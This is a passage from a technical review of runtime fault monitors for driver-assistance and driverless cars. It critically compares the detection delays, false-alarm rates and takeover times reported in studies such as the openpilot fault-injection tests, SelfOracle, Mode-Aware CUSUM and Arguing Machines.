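The fall in forward collisions overstates how well the monitor worked, because the table counts only one outcome per run. A car that leaves its lane before it reaches the vehicle ahead cannot then run into it, so earlier lane departures may have replaced some of the 97 forward collisions that no longer occurred. The monitor must have switched controllers in many runs, since the outcomes changed so much. Chen and colleagues report how often and how quickly emergency braking and the driver intervened, but give no such figures for the monitor. Without them, readers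 cannot tell a late alarm from a prompt alarm followed by bad driving.

The backup's bad driving is the more likely explanation for the false-distance runs. That fault didn't affect openpilot's estimate of the lane, so openpilot could still steer, but the backup took over the steering anyway. openpilot itself has little margin in these scenarios, and in one of them it came within 7 centimetres of a lane line without any fault. A network that copies it with small errors could easily cross the line. The backup's inputs also include its own recent commands, so a small steering error at one step can affect the next. A better design might have replaced only the throttle command, or just braked.

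The rule for returning control may have made things worse. openpilot regains control after a single update in which its command agrees with the backup's, and the total then restarts at zero. If openpilot still has a false distance, the two commands can briefly match by chance, for example while openpilot changes from braking to accelerating. openpilot then drives on false data until the total reaches the threshold again. Requiring agreement for a second or two would avoid this but would also leave a poor backup in control for longer.

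For false curvature, the steering fault itself causes the accidents, and the backup prevented 40% of them. The remaining 60% may have happened because the detector was slow and let the car drift too far before the switch, or because the backup steered poorly and let the car leave the lane afterward. A simulator can provide a perfect backup, so rerunning the faults with one would measure the detector alone.

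### What a slower driver costs

When only the driver could intervene in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the share of accidents prevented varied with the reaction time as follows.

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
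| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

With false curvature, drivers who reacted in 1.5 seconds prevented over a quarter fewer accidents than those who reacted in 1.0. With false distances, the drop came when reaction time rose from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. If a monitor adds half a second of detection delay, it could therefore prevent far fewer accidents or nearly as many, depending on the fault and on how quickly the driver reacts. The figures are also noisy, since drivers who took 3.0 seconds did slightly better than those who took 2.5 for both single faults.

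These drivers never responded to the accumulator. They braked after a collision warning, a sudden acceleration or a vehicle cutting in, and when the car drove too fast or too close to the one ahead. They steered when the car came within half a metre of a lane line. So no run tested the sequence in which the accumulated error passes the threshold, the assistance stops and the driver takes over.

In the runs with both faults, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver combined with emergency braking and limits on openpilot's commands prevented only 50.0% to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues blame emergency braking, which had priority over the driver, but their results don't fit that explanation well. With the command limits and no emergency braking, the driver prevented 38.3%, and adding emergency braking raised the figure. They did not test the driver with emergency braking alone,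 so the cause remains unclear. These results are a reason for caution about adding a monitor that disengages the assistance, since it would be another safety mechanism.

### Nobody counted the false activations

Chen and colleagues do not report how often the monitor switched controllers when nothing was wrong. Their 120 fault-free runs tested openpilot by itself. They state that the allowance keeps error from accumulating in normal conditions, but this is its intended purpose, not a measured result. They give no values for the allowance or the threshold, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from the published design.

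The fault-free runs would have been too short anyway to show whether the monitor meets the example budget used earlier, one false activation per 1,000 hours. At 100 seconds each, they add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Even if the monitor had been running in all of them without a false activation, that would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.9 an hour.

The omission matters more because the backup drives badly. A false activation would transfer control from openpilot, when nothing is wrong, to a network that, in the false-distance runs, left its lane or had a side collision about two times in three. Many of those runs involved demanding traffic, so the risk on an empty road is probably lower. But a detector that looks useful in 360 faulty runs could still cause more accidents than it prevents over months of ordinary driving.

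### SelfOracle and its false alarms

Older research did measure false alarms. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated self-driving cars that steer from camera images. The details below come from the preprint (Stocco and Calzana, 2019).

SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on images from normal driving. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar scenes poorly, and SelfOracle measures the mismatch as the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. One version predicts the current image from the preceding ones, which makes it more like the other monitors described here. The monitor averages the mismatch over recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

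For the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose the level that only a share ε of those errors should exceed:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F is the cumulative form of the fitted curve. With ε = 0.01, one normal frame in a hundred should exceed θ before any averaging.

The SelfOracle study tested three driving networks on three tracks at up to 30 mph, each in normal conditions and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog, for a total of 72 simulations. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before a crash or a departure from the road. SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

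A 1% false-alarm rate means roughly 12 false alarms an hour, because the rate applies to windows of about three seconds and an hour contains around 1,200 of them. The results for DAVE-2, a steering network from NVIDIA, cover two thresholds with one of the better autoencoders.

| ε | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | Approximate rate per hour | Alarms in bad conditions that preceded a failure |
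|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 4.2% of windows | 50 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 54.6% | 0.3% of windows | 4 | 37% |

With the stricter threshold, SelfOracle missed almost half of the failures and would still have interrupted a driver about every 15 minutes. At lower values of ε, the detection and false-alarm rates both fell close to zero, which the preprint says made the predictor useless. In theory, a CUSUM can make false alarms much rarer while adding only a small delay. SelfOracle couldn't achieve this, at least in this form, because the images before many failures weren't unusual enough to stand out.

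The results in the last column are not as bad as they look, because SelfOracle's alarm counts as false if a car drives through heavy rain that its network has never seen and happens to stay on the road. Many drivers would still want the warning, though they would be less happy if the car disengaged.

The SelfOracle study also doesn't show whether a monitor prevents crashes, which is the question Chen and colleagues tried to answer. The researchers recorded the drives and ran the monitor on the images afterwards, so no alarm changed what a car did. They assumed that an alarm more than four seconds before a failure gives enough time to avoid it.

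### Teaching the monitor which alarms were false

Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to reduce these false alarms. They traced many of them to scenes that are normal but rare in the training data, such as an unusual stretch of track. Their method looks for frames that exceed the threshold while the car is driving well. It judges the driving by either the car's distance from the centre of the road or the steering network's uncertainty. It then retrains the autoencoder, giving more weight to the frames that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

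With the largest autoencoder tested, trained with a loss designed for this type of network, the average number of falsely flagged frames per track fell from 149 to 3 when driving was judged by road position, and to 11 when it was judged by uncertainty. Three seconds before failures in rain, the monitor also detected 91% of them, up from 73%, and 90% of its alarms were correct, up from 70%.

These are large improvements, but they come from an easy test. The cars drove the same three tracks in the same sunny weather before and after retraining, so almost no scene was new to the monitor. The simulator also supplied the car's exact distance from the centre of the road. A real car estimates that distance with a camera, and if the estimate is wrong, the method could label a true alarm as false and train the monitor not to flag the fault. A slowly developing fault poses the same risk, because the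 car still drives well at first.

Later work in the same line of research looked for better quantities to monitor. *ThirdEye* (2022) uses attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares several estimates of the driving network's uncertainty. A monitor could accumulate either quantity, though neither is a prediction error.

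### Monitors that adjust their own safety margin

Lin and colleagues predict the danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the positions of a simulated driverless car over the next five steps and calculates how close it will come to an obstacle. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance, beyond a fixed safety distance, is smaller than a margin Cₜ. The margin follows the adaptive conformal method described earlier, and a running quantity δₜ controls it:

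δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the last forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin (a miss), and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. A lower δₜ means a wider margin. This is close to an accumulator that allows one miss in ten, except that accumulated error makes the monitor more cautious about collisions instead of ending the assistance, as it would in a disengaging monitor.

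Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a small car driving through corridors and on a race car among other vehicles. They then disturbed the controllers, for example by deleting five of the small car's 21 laser distance readings. The table compares plain forecasts, forecasts with the adaptive margin, and a version with the margin that also retrains the forecaster on the situations it got wrong.

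| Situation | Method | Collisions predicted | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, normal | Plain forecast | 40% | 93% |
| | Adaptive margin | 90% | 56% |
| Small car, five readings missing | Plain forecast | 48% | 100% |
| | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% |
| | Adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% |
| Race car, five other vehicles | Plain forecast | 82% | 71% |
| | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% |
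| | Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 59% |

In normal conditions, the adaptive margin more than doubled the share of collisions predicted, but false alarms rose from 7% to 44% of all alarms. That may be worthwhile for a driverless car that can briefly slow down. If each alarm disengaged a Level 2 car's assistance, nearly half of the disengagements would be false, even in a test where collisions are far more common than on a road. Retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy in the race-car test but reduced accuracy further when laser readings were missing.

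As in the openpilot study, the monitor had perfect information. It received the exact positions of the car, the walls and the other vehicles, so the missing readings affected only the controller. The monitor raised alarms, but they did not trigger any action.

### A 2026 test with a fallback

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, did let the monitor act. Their simulated driverless car receives route commands, some of them faulty, such as one that skips a required checkpoint or enters a forbidden area. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if they would be unsafe or make the trip impossible to complete. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The monitor does not accumulate prediction error.

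Over 108 faulty runs, the share of successful trips rose from 44% without the monitor to 73% with it. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failures and found that the fallback had already activated in all of them. In nine, detection was late or absent. In most of the others, the monitor had detected the problem in time, but the fallback couldn't recover, often because of dense traffic. A detector can prevent only accidents that the controller or person taking over can avoid, and Chen and colleagues' results also support this conclusion.

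Unlike Chen and colleagues, Tsai and Hariri measured false interventions. In fault-free runs, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it looked. It rejected 8% at four steps, the setting they recommend, 11% at six and 2% at eight, with no clear pattern. The success rates in these runs are all multiples of one sixth, so each setting may have had as few as six runs, which would be too few to establish how often false interventions happen.

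### What the simulators leave out

Simulated roads are too clean to produce realistic mismatch. Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on a dry motorway on a bright morning. They could change the road's grip but not the lighting, because add-on lighting software made openpilot drive worse even without a fault. With grip reduced by 75%, as on ice, the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 18.3% of the accidents from false curvature, compared with 47.3% on a dry road. They did not test the accumulating monitor on the slippery road. On a real road, gusts, worn tyres, faded lane markings and low sun would all add ordinary mismatch, and the designer would have to raise the allowance or threshold to tolerate it. Detection is therefore probably faster in a clean simulation than it would be on a real road.

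A simulator can run thousands of hours of fault-free driving, which would give a tight estimate of the monitor's false-alarm rate, but only for the disturbances that the simulator's programmers included.

Simulation could answer some questions these studies left open. Researchers could repeat the openpilot faults with a monitor that disengages the assistance, then vary the time before the driver responds. They could also disengage the assistance at random moments when nothing is wrong, including in bends, and count how often the car leaves its lane. These runs would give a first estimate of whether the monitor prevents more crashes than its false aborts cause.

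The estimate would depend heavily on the simulated driver, who always responds after a fixed delay that the researchers chose and always steers back towards the centre of the lane. A real driver looking at a phone may respond much later, turn the wheel too far, or brake when they need to steer.

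## Recorded driving and robot field runs: detection delay and false alarms

Recordings of real traffic contain the ordinary prediction errors that simulators leave out. In 2024, Guo and colleagues used such recordings to measure how quickly a CUSUM reacts when those errors grow. Their monitor is for driverless cars and accumulates errors in the predicted paths of other vehicles, so it could not detect a weak steering motor. The accumulator works like the ones described earlier.

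### Delays of three, five and eight samples

The recordings came from three public datasets: about 50 minutes of labelled city traffic from ApolloScape, 45 minutes from NGSIM on two American motorways, and 1,000 short scenes from nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. Two neural networks, GRIP++ and FQA, predicted where a chosen vehicle would go next. The main measure of prediction error was the average distance between the vehicle's predicted and actual positions.

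The recordings contain no labelled faults, so Guo and colleagues created their own. They altered one frame of the vehicle's past path to make the prediction worse while keeping the motion physically plausible. With GRIP++, this raised the average error from 1.68 to 4.15 metres on ApolloScape and from 5.82 to 8.16 metres on nuScenes.

They then tuned five detectors to the same mean time to false alarm and ran 10,000 trials of each. These are the mean detection delays for GRIP++ on ApolloScape.

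| Detector | What the designer knows about the errors | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | full distributions with and without the fault | 3 samples |
| CUSUM | full distribution without the fault, mean and variance with it | 5 samples |
| CUSUM | only the mean and variance in both cases | 8 samples |
| Z-score | recent average and spread | 15 samples |
| Chi-square | both distributions, compared over a window | 50 samples |

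The Z-score test compares each error with the average of recent errors. Errors from a lasting fault soon become part of that average, which probably explains much of the test's delay.

The CUSUM versions differ because those with cruder knowledge add less to the total at each step. During the fault, the total gained an average of 1.98 per sample with full knowledge, 0.95 with partial knowledge of the fault, and 0.54 with partial knowledge of both distributions. In one illustrated run with a threshold of 7, the fault began at sample 490 and the alarm came at 504. This 14-sample delay fits the crudest version, which would take about 13 samples (7/0.54) to reach the threshold. The gains are uncertain, however. For FQA with full knowledge, the paper gives the average gain as 1.01 in one place and 0.20 in another, and the lower value would make detection five times slower.

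ApolloScape records positions twice a second, so if successive samples are successive frames, the three CUSUM delays are 1.5, 2.5 and 4 seconds. GRIP++ predicts six frames ahead, so the monitor must also wait three seconds after each prediction before it can calculate the average error. Together these delays come to 4.5 to 7 seconds, which is more time than the car in the motorway bend had. Scoring only the first half-second of each prediction would shorten the wait, but it would miss the largest errors, which the altered paths caused at the end of the prediction.

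A threshold of 7 would also be low for a car. If the errors are independent and the designer knows their full distributions, it guarantees an average of at least e⁷ (about 1,100) samples between false alarms, or about nine minutes at two samples a second. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would require a threshold of up to 15.8. The detection delay would then be about 8 samples with the same knowledge, and about 17 samples, or more than eight seconds, if the designer knew only the mean and variance of the errors during the fault.

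A designer who knows nothing about the fault has to assume a minimum shift, and it is safer to assume one that is too small than one that is too large. When the true shift was 2.5, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 detected it, but those designed for 5 and 10 did not. For normal errors, the allowance subtracted at each step is usually half the assumed shift, so a design for 5 subtracts 2.5 and cancels the fault exactly.

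### One threshold for easy and difficult traffic

Guo and Su found that ordinary errors in these datasets are a mixture of a low and a high mode, so a fixed threshold that suits one kind of traffic fails in another. The mixture depends on the predictor as well as the road. The high mode had 22.5% of the weight for GRIP++ and 42.3% for FQA on ApolloScape, compared with 5.9% and 19.2% on the NGSIM motorways. A carmaker that replaced its prediction network would have to recalibrate the monitor even for roads it had already recorded.

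Guo and Su's solution, Mode-Aware CUSUM, keeps a separate total and threshold for each mode. For each new error ε, it works as follows.

1. It selects the mode m, low (0) or high (1), with the larger value of πₘfₘ(ε). Here πₘ is the mode's usual share and fₘ its error density.
2. It calculates the standard deviation σₘ of the last 50 errors assigned to that mode, then sets dₘ = rₘσₘ, with r₀ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.3.
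3. It calculates a new threshold, hₘ = (2/dₘ²) × ln((1 − β)/α), from the target rates of false alarms (α) and missed faults (β).
4. It moves the working threshold θₘ a tenth of the way from its old value towards hₘ.
5. It adds ln(g(ε)/fₘ(ε)) to that mode's total, where g is the error density under a fault, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm sounds if the total reaches θₘ.

If both target rates are 5% and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the low mode and 2 in the high mode, the thresholds are 23.6 and 16.4, respectively. The noisier traffic doesn't need a higher threshold to allow for the noise, because the log-likelihood ratio in step 5 already compares each error with the usual errors of its mode.

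Step 3 is a rule of thumb that calculates a number of readings by dividing the evidence needed for a decision by a measure of the evidence in each reading. Step 5 then compares that number with a total of evidence, which is a different quantity. The optimality results for the ordinary CUSUM therefore don't automatically apply, and a designer has to check the false-alarm rate by experiment.

### What mode awareness gains

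To test the method, Guo and Su generated artificial sequences of 3,000 errors in which the mode changed in four ways. They compared Mode-Aware CUSUM with a CUSUM that uses one distribution for all traffic, with 5,000 runs each.

| How the mode changes | Delay, one distribution | Delay, mode-aware | Steps between false alarms, one distribution | Steps between false alarms, mode-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
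| It stays the same | 12.3 steps | 11.8 steps | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| It persists, then switches at random | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| It follows an arbitrary sequence | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| It is random at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

When a mode persists for a while, as it does on real roads, the detection delay falls by 40% and false alarms become rarer. When the mode is random at every step, the table of results lists a 14.6% improvement, but the improvement calculated from the delays is only 6.5%. The figure of 3,000 steps for a constant mode equals the length of each run, so it may partly reflect when the simulation stopped.

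Even the better figures are poor for a car. At two steps a second, a false alarm every 2,200 steps is one every 18 minutes. In another test, which used recorded traffic with altered paths, the detection delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the fault and 12.4 with none, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.035. Guo and Su define this rate as one divided by the mean time to false alarm, so 0.035 would mean a false alarm about every 29 steps.

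Because faults were rare in the recorded traffic, most flagged readings were false alarms, even with the mode-aware CUSUM. Its average precision, which is the share of flagged readings that were faulty averaged over different detection levels, was 0.11 for GRIP++ and 0.20 for FQA. That was more than double the precision of the CUSUM with one distribution, which scored 0.05 for GRIP++ and 0.08 for FQA.

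### Whether the threshold can learn to accept a fault

In Mode-Aware CUSUM, a fault that makes the errors more variable lowers the raw threshold in step 3, so the alarm tends to come sooner. If the standard deviation doubles, this threshold falls to a quarter of its previous value. For faults of this kind, this counters the objection that a monitor with an adaptive threshold may come to treat a lasting fault as normal.

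A fault that makes errors less variable is more of a problem. A frozen sensor could produce almost the same error at every step. If that error is large, the window of 50 readings first mixes old and new values, so the spread rises and the threshold falls. Once the window holds only the frozen value, the spread approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit. The monitor has to raise the alarm before then. It usually would, since typical delays are 8 to 12 steps, but a weak fault could take longer to detect.

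The objection is strongest in step 1, where the monitor chooses the mode. Suppose errors average 1 metre on easy roads and 4 metres on difficult ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer expects a fault to produce errors of 6. A fault on an easy motorway raises the error from 1 metre to 4. The monitor assigns these errors to the high mode, meant for difficult roads, where they are normal, and each one lowers the total by an average of 2. The total stays near zero however long the fault lasts. If the monitor had kept comparing the errors with those expected on an easy road, the total would have risen by an average of 2.5 per reading.

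Any monitor that estimates road difficulty from the same error it is meant to evaluate would have this problem. A map or a count of lane markings could provide independent evidence of difficulty, though Guo and Su found map images no more reliable than the traffic counts and speeds mentioned earlier.

### Comparing blocks of errors with a fixed reference

In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) used a fixed reference instead. Their newer monitor collects errors in blocks of 50 and pairs each error with the one before it. The pairs show how errors follow one another, so the monitor can detect unusual switching between modes even if each error looks normal by itself.

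The monitor compares the pairs in each block with pairs from normal driving, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. To calculate it, the monitor needs the similarity of any two pairs x and y, which is close to 1 if they nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/(2 × 0.8²)).

The squared discrepancy D² is the average similarity within the block, plus the average within the reference, minus twice the average between the two. It is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. An ordinary CUSUM then accumulates D:

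W = max(0, W + D − 0.05); alarm when W exceeds b.

Because its reference never changes, this monitor could detect the motorway fault that Mode-Aware CUSUM missed. A block of 4-metre errors differs greatly from a reference in which such errors are rare. The fixed reference could also cause a false alarm when a healthy car leaves the motorway and spends several blocks in difficult traffic. This depends on how long each mode lasts compared with a block, which is unclear because the paper in one place labels a probability as the chance of staying in a mode and in another treats it as the chance of switching.

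With normally distributed errors, the newer monitor's reported detection delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. With heavy-tailed errors, the newer monitor's delay rose by 18% and Mode-Aware CUSUM's by 28%. The newer monitor's delay rose less because extreme errors do not dominate its similarity measure.

The delays are hard to interpret. A monitor that tests only complete blocks of 50 takes at least 50 steps to detect a fault that begins with a new block, so it can't have a worst-case delay of 17.5. A note on computation mentions sliding windows, which could explain the shorter delay, but the theorems cover separate blocks. The paper also gives the mean time to false alarm as "≈ 2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in Guo and Su's previous paper, false alarms come about every 100 steps on average.

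The allowance is another weakness. Guo and Su set it to 0.05 because that was the average discrepancy in normal blocks. An allowance equal to the average produces no drift in the total, although they state that it produces a downward one. Without drift, a threshold ten times higher makes false alarms only about a hundred times rarer, whereas with a downward drift the time between them grows exponentially with the threshold. A slightly larger allowance would produce a downward drift but would slow detection.

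Delays from the three papers are not directly comparable either. The average error of GRIP++ on the NGSIM motorways without a fault is 4.35 metres in one paper, 7.29 in another and 0.73 in the third. Differences that large suggest that the data processing or the units changed between studies.

### A field test with an off-road robot

Kang and Seo tested a CUSUM on hazards that a small wheeled robot met in the field, with no artificial faults. Their alarm, CUSP, which was described earlier, accumulates a neural network's danger score. CUSP is an off-road alarm, not a driver-assistance system, but its field test is a rare comparison of several accumulation rules on the same real signal.

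The test covered five sites that were not in the network's training data. A navigation network drove the robot at two of them, and a person drove it remotely at the other three. The recordings contain 205 minutes of normal driving and 142 events in which a person intervened to protect the robot, for example before it slid down a slope or drove into a tree. Three people watched the video of each event and marked the first frame in which continuing looked dangerous. An alarm counted as a detection if it came between that moment and the intervention.

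CUSP detected 85 of the 142 events, while the best of nine methods adapted from other research detected 26. The median alarm came 3.7 seconds after the danger became visible, and 64 alarms came more than two seconds before the person intervened. Of all events, 22% triggered an alarm within three seconds. A 3.7-second delay is acceptable for a robot moving at walking pace, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 111 metres in that time.

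Kang and Seo set the threshold separately at each site, using the first two minutes of normal driving. They chose the lowest threshold that the total would cross no more than ten times an hour. Two minutes is too short to estimate that rate, because a single crossing already corresponds to 30 an hour. The threshold therefore had to lie just above the highest total in those two minutes, and a limit of one false alarm an hour would have given the same value.

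### Five rules on the same score

Kang and Seo also applied five rules to the same danger score and set each threshold from the same two minutes of data. Multiplying the published rates by the driving time at each site gives the number of false alarms.

| Rule | Events detected, of 142 | False alarms per hour, sites I to V | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, allowance 3 | 85 | 7.9, 9.8, 12.9, 12.2, 7.3 | 32 |
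| Single reading | 53 | 17.8, 9.8, 0.0, 15.9, 6.5 | 37 |
| Exponentially weighted moving average | 37 | 13.8, 9.8, 6.4, 15.9, 5.7 | 35 |
| Sliding sum over 4 seconds | 26 | 7.9, 9.8, 12.9, 14.7, 5.7 | 32 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 5.9, 8.4, 6.4, 19.6, 2.4 | 29 |

Of the five rules, the CUSUM detected the most events, and it raised no more false alarms than most of the others. Because all five had the same target, this is a fair comparison, which the invented example in an earlier section could not provide.

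The moving average and sliding sum did worse than a single reading, which is surprising because both use more evidence. Their lack of an allowance probably explains this. In the CUSUM, about 97% of normal readings fall below the allowance and add nothing to the total, while the average and the sum also include ordinary noise. Both also drop evidence after a few seconds, although many hazards developed more slowly. The martingale's poor result was expected in theory, because it used the 0.5/√p bet described earlier, whose stake shrinks during normal driving.

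The size of the CUSUM's lead depends partly on one site and on how the network was trained. At site II, where the robot often drove into bushes and trees, the CUSUM detected 40 of 50 events and the single-reading rule detected 20. At the other sites, the CUSUM detected 45 events and the single-reading rule 33. Kang and Seo also trained the network to give sharper peaks during clear hazards, which suits the CUSUM because it counts only readings far above normal. With simpler training that weighted all events equally, the CUSUM detected 45 events, fewer than the 53 that the single-reading rule detected with the final score.

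There is no sign that the sliding sum's window or the moving average's memory was tuned as carefully as the CUSUM's allowance. A longer window might have helped. The results therefore favour a CUSUM with a high allowance over these versions of the other rules, but don't show how well the other rules could perform with the best settings.

### Why ten false alarms an hour is too many in a car

The CUSUM's false-alarm rates ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour and exceeded the budget of ten at two of the five sites. The highest rate, at site III, comes from two false alarms in 9.3 minutes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 47 an hour. The measured driving time also includes the two-minute warm-up, which by design contains no false alarms.

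At this false-alarm rate, a driver who used assistance for 300 hours a year would get about 3,000 false aborts a year. At 108 km/h, that is one about every 11 kilometres. The earlier example budget of one per 1,000 hours is 10,000 times stricter.

On the robot, most alarms were still correct, with 85 detected events and 32 false alarms, because the robot met a hazard roughly every minute and a half. If a car had one real fault per 1,000 hours and the same monitor detected 60% of such faults, fewer than one abort in 10,000 would be justified. The alarm also left the robot's commands unchanged, so a false alarm only took up the operator's attention.

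Raising the threshold to meet a car's limit on false alarms would probably lose many of the detections. At the three sites where a person drove, detection levelled off at about 60% even when more false alarms were allowed, so the remaining hazards did not raise the network's score enough to cross any reasonable threshold.

### Arguing Machines and Tesla Autopilot

An older experiment, *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017), used recordings from an actual Level 2 system, Tesla's first-generation Autopilot. It compared Autopilot's steering with that of a second neural network. The researchers had no access to Autopilot's software, so they used only its steering angle and a camera view of the road.

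The second network was trained on images from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. Its input was the changes between video frames over the last second, which highlight moving features such as lane markings. The monitor limited both steering angles to 10 degrees on either side, divided them by 10, and summed the differences between them over 30 video frames, or one second. It flagged a disagreement when the sum passed 10, which corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees.

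The monitor uses a sliding-window sum with no allowance, so a steady difference of 3 degrees would never trigger it. The 10-degree limit would also make it miss some larger differences. If Autopilot steered 12 degrees in a sharp bend and the second network steered 25, the monitor would reduce both to 10 and calculate a difference of zero.

Fridman and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,500 disengagements, some started by the driver and some by Autopilot. The monitor correctly classified 90.4% of one-second windows, half taken from periods around a disengagement and half from other driving. In the abstract, they describe the result as predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging, but in the main text they treat every disengagement as a sign of a difficult scene.

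The monitor would be much less useful on the road than its accuracy suggests, because disengagements occupy little of the driving time. If all 6,500 disengagements took place in the 420 hours and each accounts for six seconds, they cover 2.6% of the driving. If the monitor misclassified 9.6% of the seconds both near disengagements and elsewhere, it would correctly flag about 84 seconds an hour and wrongly flag about 337. Many flagged seconds would be adjacent and form a single alarm, but only a fifth of the flagged time would be near a disengagement.

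Takeovers are also an imperfect measure of faults. Drivers disengaged Autopilot 15 times an hour, and many of these disengagements were probably routine, such as when leaving the motorway. Each disengagement period included the second after the takeover, when the driver's steering could cause the disagreement. The second network had also learned from Autopilot's steering, so it may have repeated Autopilot's regular mistakes and produced no disagreement.

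Training a monitor on takeovers may also teach it to recognise danger too late, because drivers take over only after noticing the problem. When Kang and Seo trained their network on the moment of intervention rather than the earlier moment when danger became visible, the CUSUM detected 34 events instead of 85.

Fridman and colleagues also installed the monitor in a Tesla Model S. The monitor displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds of receiving an image, and in an evening rush-hour demonstration it warned the driver of several difficult situations. They did not report the number of false warnings, and the monitor never disengaged Autopilot.

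### What replay leaves out

When researchers replay a recording through a monitor, the car in the recording follows the same path whether the monitor disengages at once, late or not at all. They can measure how long after the fault the alarm came, but they can't tell whether the alarm would have prevented a crash or whether disengaging on a false alarm would have caused one.

Artificial faults in recorded data have a similar limitation. On the road, a wrong prediction can make the car brake or steer, which changes what its sensors record next and therefore the next prediction. In the Guo and Su papers, altering one vehicle's path has no effect on the car carrying the monitor. Real mismatch could grow faster as the car moves into unfamiliar situations, or disappear once the car brakes and the other vehicle pulls away.

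Once the driver takes over and corrects the steering, nobody can observe whether Autopilot would have recovered by itself, so an alarm just before a takeover may or may not have been necessary. An alarm without a takeover may have been false, or it may have marked a danger that the driver failed to notice.

The recordings are also too short to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough for use in cars. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in the 45 minutes of NGSIM recordings, this would show with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about four an hour. Carmakers could get a much tighter limit by replaying thousands of hours from their own fleets, but they would still have to test separately how drivers respond when the assistance stops.

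## Driver experiments: how people respond when assistance stops

Researchers measure how people cope with an abort by stopping the assistance during a drive in a simulator or on a closed track. Most record the takeover time, which runs from the request to take over or the critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

### Level 2 drivers on a test track

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, put 25 people in a car with prototype Level 2 assistance for 90 minutes. An experimenter in the car kept them busy with tasks such as writing an email or entering an address. The car prompted each person 18 times to take back control, although nothing was wrong. Half of the prompts used only a light, and the other half added a signal felt through the seat. At the end, the experimenter unexpectedly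 made the car drift out of its lane, and the car gave both signals as the drift began.

| Request | Mean time to regain control |
|---|---|
| Light and seat signal, no hazard | 1.3 s |
| Light and seat signal, as the car began to drift | 1.2 s |
| Light only, all types | 4.8 s |
| Red light only | 2.9 s |
| Yellow light only | 6.3 s |

Some drivers missed the yellow light altogether, which is unsurprising when their eyes were on a screen.

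The seat signal saved 3.5 seconds on average, more than most changes to the threshold could save. In the earlier rough calculation for correlated errors, reducing false alarms from one an hour to one per 1,000 hours added 2.6 seconds to the detection delay. For a distracted driver, a better alert could therefore save more time than that reduction in false alarms adds.

### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the assistance goes wrong without any alert, and the driver has to notice the problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes the common case in which the system's model of the road doesn't match the real hazard, so it never asks the driver to take over. With a monitor that detects the error, the driver gets an alert.

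Louw, Kuo, Romano and colleagues (2019) studied silent lane-keeping failures in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*. According to *From Awareness to Intent*, drivers who were busy with other tasks responded more slowly and left their lane more often. The same paper also cites an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they had been driving manually.

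*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and provides the best estimate of how much time a takeover request saves. In studies that tested drivers both with and without a request, the request shortened the mean takeover time by 0.58 seconds. Across all the studies, the mean was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but the studies without requests mostly tested Level 2 assistance, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway. Comparing results within the same study avoids this problem.

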